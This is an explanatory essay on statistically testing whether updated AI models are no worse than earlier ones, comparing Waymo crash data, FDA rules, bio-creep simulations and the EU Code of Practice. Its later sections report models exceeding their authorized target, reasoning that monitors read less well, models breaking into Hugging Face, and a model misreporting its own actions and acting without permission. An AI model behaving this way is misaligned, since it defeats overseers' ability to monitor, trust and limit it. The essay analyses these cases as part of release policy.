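Waymo reports a 100% reduction in serious crashes in Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta, but the evidence is much stronger in some cities than in others. The Los Angeles data rule out a rate above a third of the human rate, while the Atlanta data are compatible with a rate 60% higher than the human rate. In an earlier update, Waymo noted that a typical driver would have had about 1.2 serious crashes over the miles its cars had driven in Atlanta, where they had none. A fleet with the same serious-crash rate as human drivers would have had no serious crashes over that distance 30% of the time.

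Assessments of a single city can also conflict. The Carscoops headline *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) presents Austin as an exception, but Waymo's own figures show 84% fewer injury crashes there. The two may count different kinds of crash.

### Deaths and software versions

Deaths are still too rare to compare, and Waymo counts them together with serious injuries. At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would cause about three deaths in 271 million miles, the distance Waymo has covered. Their test requires 275 million miles without a death, slightly more than Waymo's total, and a single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million. The national rate is also a poor benchmark for taxis on city streets.

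Waymo now drives more than 4 million miles a week, so 275 million miles take about 16 months. If every software update reset the count, a company that updated more often than every 16 months could never complete the comparison. Serious crashes are common enough to allow a faster comparison. Given the human rate of such crashes in Waymo's cities, about 14 million miles without one would be enough, which Waymo drives in about three and a half weeks.

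Waymo's totals combine many software versions, so a good record from older software could hide a problem in the latest. Two of its reports allow a rough check. After about 170 million miles, Waymo reported 92% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, and after 271 million it reported 95% fewer. Both percentages are consistent with the same total of three serious crashes, so the last 100 million miles apparently added none, while human drivers would have had about 21 over that distance. If so, those miles alone put Waymo's rate below about 14% of the human rate, which is nearly as strong a result as the full record gives. That result is still an average over the versions that ran in those months, so it could miss a fault in one that ran for only a week or two.

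### Milder failures as a stand-in

Milder crashes give much faster feedback. Over 4 million miles, human drivers in Waymo's cities would have about 15 injury crashes, and Waymo has about 3. A doubling of Waymo's rate would start to show within weeks. But to draw conclusions about deaths, a company has to assume that the fraction of injury crashes that are fatal stays the same.

Waymo's data give reason for caution about that assumption. If serious crashes had fallen by the same 82% as injury crashes, there would have been about ten serious crashes instead of three. Predicting from the milder crashes would have understated the improvement in serious ones, and overstating it would be dangerous.

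The share can change partly because the mix of crashes can change. Compared with human drivers, Waymo had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, but only 48% fewer front-to-rear injury crashes. It had 9 head-on crashes that set off an airbag where human drivers would have had 13, a difference too small to be statistically significant. Suppose an update halved Waymo's 88 front-to-rear injury crashes and doubled its 7 pedestrian ones. Its total number of injury crashes would fall by about a fifth, even though a car that hits a pedestrian is far more likely to kill someone than one that is hit from behind.

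The company with the assistant could use small dosing errors in the same way. If they were 50 times as common as dangerous ones, its limit of 1 dangerous error in 10,000 requests would correspond to small errors on 0.5% of requests, and about 600 requests without a small error would be enough to check that. But if an update made dosing errors larger, leaving only ten small ones for each dangerous one, the same test could pass a version with five times the allowed rate of dangerous errors. A rise in small errors is therefore a good reason to stop a release, but a fall is weaker evidence of safety, because the ratio has to hold for the new version too, and checking it means counting the rare failures the company hoped to avoid counting.

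### When small declines add up

A company that compares each candidate only with the version before it can let performance fall over many releases. If each of twelve releases is allowed to be 2 points worse than the last, the total decline could reach 24 points. That is unlikely, because a candidate that is 2 points worse passes at most 5% of the time. But with enough data, a candidate that is 1 point worse will nearly always pass, and twelve such releases would lower performance by 12 points.

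Relative tolerances compound across releases. If each of twelve releases is allowed to double the failure rate, the rate can rise 4,096-fold, from one failure in a million uses to one in 244. A fixed limit on the candidate's failure rate, such as 1 in 10,000, does not drift this way because it does not depend on the previous version's rate.

The risk of a false release also accumulates. If all twelve candidates were bad and each had an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance of at least one false release would be about 46%. This is the maximum, because any good candidates among the twelve would lower it. To keep the risk for the whole year within 5%, the company could divide the 5% by twelve. The zero-failure test would then need about 54,800 clean requests per slice instead of 29,956.

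Drug researchers use "bio-creep" to mean the gradual decline that can occur when each new drug only has to be about as good as the last one approved. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated the same process for diagnostic software that its maker keeps updating. They measured sensitivity, the share of sick patients that the software detects, and specificity, the share of healthy patients that it clears. An update passed if it was better on one measure and no more than 5 points worse on the other.

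In one simulation, each candidate was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 better on the other, and the two measures took turns. Each change looked acceptable, but every pair of changes left both measures 1.25 points lower. In another, the candidates improved for a while and then alternated between long declines and long recoveries. The table shows the sensitivity of the software in use at the end:

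| Each candidate has to match | Steady decline (started at 78.8%) | Improvement, then ups and downs (started at 69.7%) |
|---|---|---|
| The latest approved version | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| The first version only | 77.9% | 74.9% |
| Every approved version | 77.8% | 79.9% |

Comparing each candidate with the latest version allowed the steady decline. Comparing with the first version prevented most of it but failed in the other simulation. Once the software had improved, almost any candidate could beat the original, so later versions lost part of the gain. Feng and colleagues therefore require a candidate to match every version approved so far. They test it against the oldest first and stop at the first failure, which lets them use the full error rate in each comparison. They also set an error budget for any stretch of 15 periods, so that the risk cannot build up unnoticed. A variant returns some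 of the budget to developers whose software proves better than an earlier benchmark.

The stricter policy can delay real progress. In a simulation where the software learned from a growing set of patients and most updates were improvements, average sensitivity over the whole period was 82.5% under the stricter policy and 92.2% when every update was approved without a test. A policy that suits a developer whose updates are mostly harmful can therefore harm patients when most updates are improvements.

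The guarantee also assumes that the patients stay broadly the same. When Feng and colleagues let the ranking of the versions change over time, their policy approved versions that looked better only temporarily. Its final sensitivity was 63%, compared with 77% for keeping the first version throughout. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) addresses this weakness and notes that the earlier guarantee requires the data to come from the same distribution for the whole period. An assistant's users change what they ask with every school term, election and new product, so a company would have to keep the old versions and rerun them on current requests instead of relying on their old scores.

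Feng and colleagues concede that no automatic policy of this kind can control errors indefinitely without giving up much of the benefit of updating. They suggest using the automatic tests for routine updates and having experts review the software thoroughly every couple of years.

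## How much decline regulators and developers allow

Feng and colleagues chose the 5-point tolerance in their simulations, and nothing in the statistics required that value. Every non-inferiority test requires someone to choose a tolerance, and that choice largely determines how much testing a company needs.

The FDA made such a choice for diabetes drugs in 2008, after researchers linked a popular one, rosiglitazone, to heart attacks. Before approval, a manufacturer had to rule out an 80% increase in heart attacks, strokes and similar events. It then had to rule out a 30% increase, usually in a further trial after approval. If a drug does not raise the risk, ruling out an 80% increase with 90% power takes about 122 such events, and ruling out a 30% increase takes about 611. If 2% of patients have an event each year, that means following about 6,100 people for a year for the first limit and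 30,600 for the second. The FDA had to use judgment to choose 30% rather than 20% or 40%, weighing the harm from a risk it might miss against the cost and delay of larger trials.

By the time the agency withdrew the rule in 2020, the trials had found no increase in heart attacks or strokes, and had shown that some of the drugs prevented them. But an overall limit can still allow a specific harm. In a trial of saxagliptin with 16,492 patients, the combined rate of heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths did not change, while hospital admissions for heart failure rose by 27%.

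### "Similarly safe or safer" in Europe

European rules for AI include a direct comparison between a new model and an older one. It appears in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues drafted and which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories have to assess four risks before releasing a powerful model: weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control, large cyberattacks and mass manipulation. For any of these, a company can skip part of the work if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. It has to meet these conditions:

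- The company foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause that kind of harm.
- On relevant quick benchmarks, all of the new model's scores are no higher than the reference model's, "within a negligible margin of error".
- The company knows of no difference between the models, and has no other reason, to expect a material increase in the risk.

Lower scores count as safer because the concern is what a more capable model could do. The clause therefore does not protect users from a loss of quality, and a model that had become much worse at Swahili could still satisfy it.

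The clause gives no figure for "negligible". Some allowance is necessary, because a model exactly as capable as the reference would have only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of scoring no higher than it on every one of ten independent benchmarks. But if the allowance is simply the sampling error, a company can widen it by asking fewer questions. The no-detected-harm rule has the same flaw. The Code partly guards against this by requiring companies to allow for measurement error with a "sufficiently wide safety margin". That is closer to a non-inferiority test, which could require many questions. If the company set the margin at one percentage point and the two models differed on 10% of questions, it would need about 6,200 questions per benchmark for 80% power. The Code's glossary, which the website *AI Act Documents* reproduces, lists large enough samples and measures of statistical power among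 the signs of a sound evaluation, but gives no figures for either.

This undefined word helps determine which models qualify for exemptions. A company whose model qualifies does not need outside evaluators to test it for that risk, and if the model qualifies generally, the company does not have to publish a summary of its safety report. In *The EU Code of Practice*, Siméon Campos gives the example of a developer that trains three related models at once and demonstrates the safety of one of them. The reference model must have either gone through the full assessment or been on the market before the Code appeared. A model that skipped parts of the assessment therefore seems unable to serve as the next reference, which would limit bio-creep.

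Most flagship models are more capable than their predecessors, so they will rarely qualify. When they don't, the company carries out the full assessment and judges the result by criteria it wrote.

### What the FDA asks for

Under the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a manufacturer can submit in advance the changes it plans to make to a medical device's AI after approval. It can then make each covered change without a new application (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). The plan has to describe the changes, the tests that a modified version must pass and the risks involved. The manufacturer proposes the pass mark and the FDA reviews it, so the amount of decline allowed can differ between devices.

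When Congress authorized these plans in 2022, it included a safeguard against drift. A manufacturer that seeks clearance for a new device by comparing it with an existing one must use the version the FDA originally reviewed, not one later changed under a plan.

The agency demands that a drug succeed on every required endpoint, but these endpoints are outcomes, such as pain and mobility, not patient groups. Companies must present results by sex, age and race, but they do not normally have to prove that the drug works in each group. An AI company that certified 40 slices separately would hold itself to a stricter standard than most drug manufacturers face.

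The FDA has also become more open to using evidence from one group to judge another. In January 2026 it published draft guidance on Bayesian methods in drug trials, under which a company can define success as a high enough posterior probability that the drug works. The company can set that threshold to keep the usual limit on false positives, or justify it in another way. Bayesian methods can let results from adults count toward a judgment about children, which is a form of partial pooling. The company has to justify its prior distribution to the FDA beforehand, whereas an AI developer that pools results across slices usually doesn't have to convince anyone outside the company.

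### Safer overall, or safer for everyone

French railway engineers use a principle called GAMAB, short for *globalement au moins aussi bon*, or "overall at least as good". The total risk of a new system must be no higher than that of an equivalent existing one. Engineers may therefore let one hazard grow if they reduce the others by at least as much.

Minimum endogenous mortality, a German railway principle, limits how much a new system may add to any person's risk of dying. The limit is based on the death rate of children between 5 and 15, which is the lowest of any age group at about 2 in 10,000 a year. A new system may add at most a twentieth of that, or 1 in 100,000 a year. Benefits to other people can't justify exceeding the limit, but like any absolute tolerance, it allows a system far below it to become several times as dangerous.

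Britain's Automated Vehicles Act of 2024 requires ministers to write safety principles aimed at making self-driving vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and at making the roads safer than they would otherwise be. The Act's safety test names no particular group of road users. A car that often failed to notice wheelchair users might still make the roads safer overall, but it would be hard to call its driving careful and competent. The Act could therefore protect particular groups, but how far it does so depends on the principles and on how regulators apply them.

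In 1978, US federal agencies adopted hiring guidelines that set a numerical tolerance for differences between groups. The agencies generally regarded a selection rate below four-fifths of the most successful group's rate as evidence of discrimination, with exceptions for differences based on very small numbers. This rule compares groups with one another and not with their own past, so an update that made an assistant equally worse for every group would satisfy it.

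### What developers report

OpenAI compares GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol in many categories, with varying precision. It gives 95% confidence intervals for a fixed set of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. For requests that combine text and images, it calls a decline on hateful content "not statistically significant", the phrase it had used for GPT-5.6 Sol's results on extremism. A reader cannot learn from this phrase how large a decline OpenAI would have accepted.

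OpenAI also ran both models on more than 54,000 simulated coding tasks, where GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehavior. The strength of that result depends on the number of flags as well as the number of tasks. If both models were equally likely to be flagged, chance would produce a split as favorable as 20 flags to 10 about 5% of the time, and one as favorable as 200 to 100 almost never. In another test, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, when given a very hard or impossible task, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorized target 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did. The improvement is obvious, but the zero-failure bound on the new rate depends on how many trials OpenAI ran.

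OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra despite a regression that it acknowledged. The model's written reasoning, which monitors read for signs of misbehavior, had become less likely to contain incriminating information. OpenAI's *Safety Overview* notes that these findings come largely from tests in which the company told the model to evade monitoring, and that the model broke safety rules less often overall. A critical commentary on the forum LessWrong, also called *GPT-6 Astra*, calls fewer attempts at misbehavior and better concealment "exactly the scary combination". Whether unnoticed misbehavior rises or falls depends on the size of both changes. If misbehavior fell by half but the share that escaped notice rose from 10% to 30%, unnoticed misbehavior would rise by half.

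That September, OpenAI decided against releasing the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), in the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. But it had regressed in two areas. It was less honest about what it had and had not done, and it pushed ahead with tasks without asking for permission. OpenAI said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

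Outsiders cannot work out what threshold OpenAI applied. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) notes that the Journal's report did not name the two evaluations on which the model did worse. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* also describes raising the company's alignment thresholds that summer, after its models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Still, the two decisions suggest that OpenAI tolerates some kinds of decline more than others. It accepted reasoning that was harder to monitor in a model that behaved better, and rejected a more capable model that behaved worse.

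### The dispute over who bears the risk

Suppose the company's 40 slices each receive a million uses a month, and that the incumbent fails seriously once in 10,000 uses in all of them. A candidate would halve that rate in 39 slices and double it in medical questions in Swahili. The company has three options:

| Decision | Serious failures a month in 39 slices | In Swahili medical questions | Total |
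|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the incumbent | 3,900 | 100 | 4,000 |
| Release the candidate everywhere | 1,950 | 200 | 2,150 |
| Release it in the 39 slices only | 1,950 | 100 | 2,050 |

If we ignore the last row, the better choice under GAMAB would be to release the candidate everywhere, which prevents 1,850 serious failures a month, but a rule against regressions in any slice would block that release.

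Defenders of the stricter rule object that the people who bear the extra failures may get nothing in return. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon argues in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) that a principle has to be justifiable to each person affected, and that we cannot simply add up many small gains to others to outweigh one person's larger loss. Here a Swahili speaker with a medical question faces one extra failure per 10,000 uses, while everyone else avoids only half a failure per 10,000, so the Swahili speaker has the strongest complaint when people are compared one at a time.

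One reply is that losses may even out. If each update made a different slice slightly worse and improved all the others, every user could be better off after a few years and might reasonably agree to the policy in advance. But the same people may keep losing, such as speakers of languages with little training data. A company could check for this by recording which slices declined in each release.

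The opposing argument starts with the people harmed by the incumbent model, who are easy to overlook because no new decision caused their harm. Holding back GPT-6 Astra because its reasoning was harder to monitor would also have delayed an improvement in security. In OpenAI's tests of hidden instructions planted in web pages and other outside content, the model resisted them 99.79% of the time, up from 96.23%, which cut failures by a factor of about 18.

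In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves estimated how waiting for safer self-driving cars would affect road deaths. In most of their scenarios, allowing the cars on the road when they were 10% safer than human drivers saved more lives than waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer, sometimes hundreds of thousands more over several decades. The result depends on assumptions about how quickly the cars would improve and how many people would use them. The comparison is also based on total deaths, so it does not address objections to how the risk is distributed.

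The same reasoning applies to how much proof to demand. Suppose a candidate has an 80% chance of halving the assistant's 4,000 monthly failures and a 20% chance of doubling them. Releasing it would prevent 800 failures a month on average, but a company that had to be 95% sure the candidate was better would keep the incumbent. In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (2019), Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat calculated the error rate that would minimize total harm in drug trials. For pancreatic cancer, which kills quickly and had no effective treatment, the best limit on false approvals was 24% to 28%, about ten times the usual 2.5%. For prostate cancer it was 1.2% to 1.5%, stricter than usual. By that standard, a single 5% limit for every slice and every kind of failure is hard to defend.

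A company can believe that no group should bear added risk without demanding proof for every group. A slice with 1,000 uses a month would take two and a half years to supply 29,956 real requests. If the company waits for them, the slice with the least data delays improvements for everyone, including its own users. Exempting small slices would avoid the delay but remove the protection from the groups whose losses are hardest to see. As a compromise, the company can demand proof in large slices, search for signs of harm in small ones, and withdraw the update from any small slice where they appear. The company should disclose that this leaves users of small slices with more of the uncertainty.

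The option in the last row of the table is often better. The company keeps the incumbent for Swahili medical questions and uses the candidate elsewhere, which avoids the extra harm and gives the fewest total failures. This option needs stricter tests, because 40 separate decisions give a bad candidate up to 40 chances to enter service somewhere. To keep the risk of any such mistake within 5%, the company has to divide the 5% by 40, which raises the zero-failure requirement from 29,956 to about 66,800 requests per slice. But a failure in one slice no longer blocks the others. A candidate that fails once in a million uses would enter service in about 37 of the 40 slices on average, but would have only a 30% chance of passing the all-or-nothing test.

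A split release requires the company to identify which slice each request belongs to and to pay for running two versions. It also works only for faults confined to a slice. It probably would not have helped with GPT-6.1 Astra, because a model that misreports its own actions can do so in any language and on any task.
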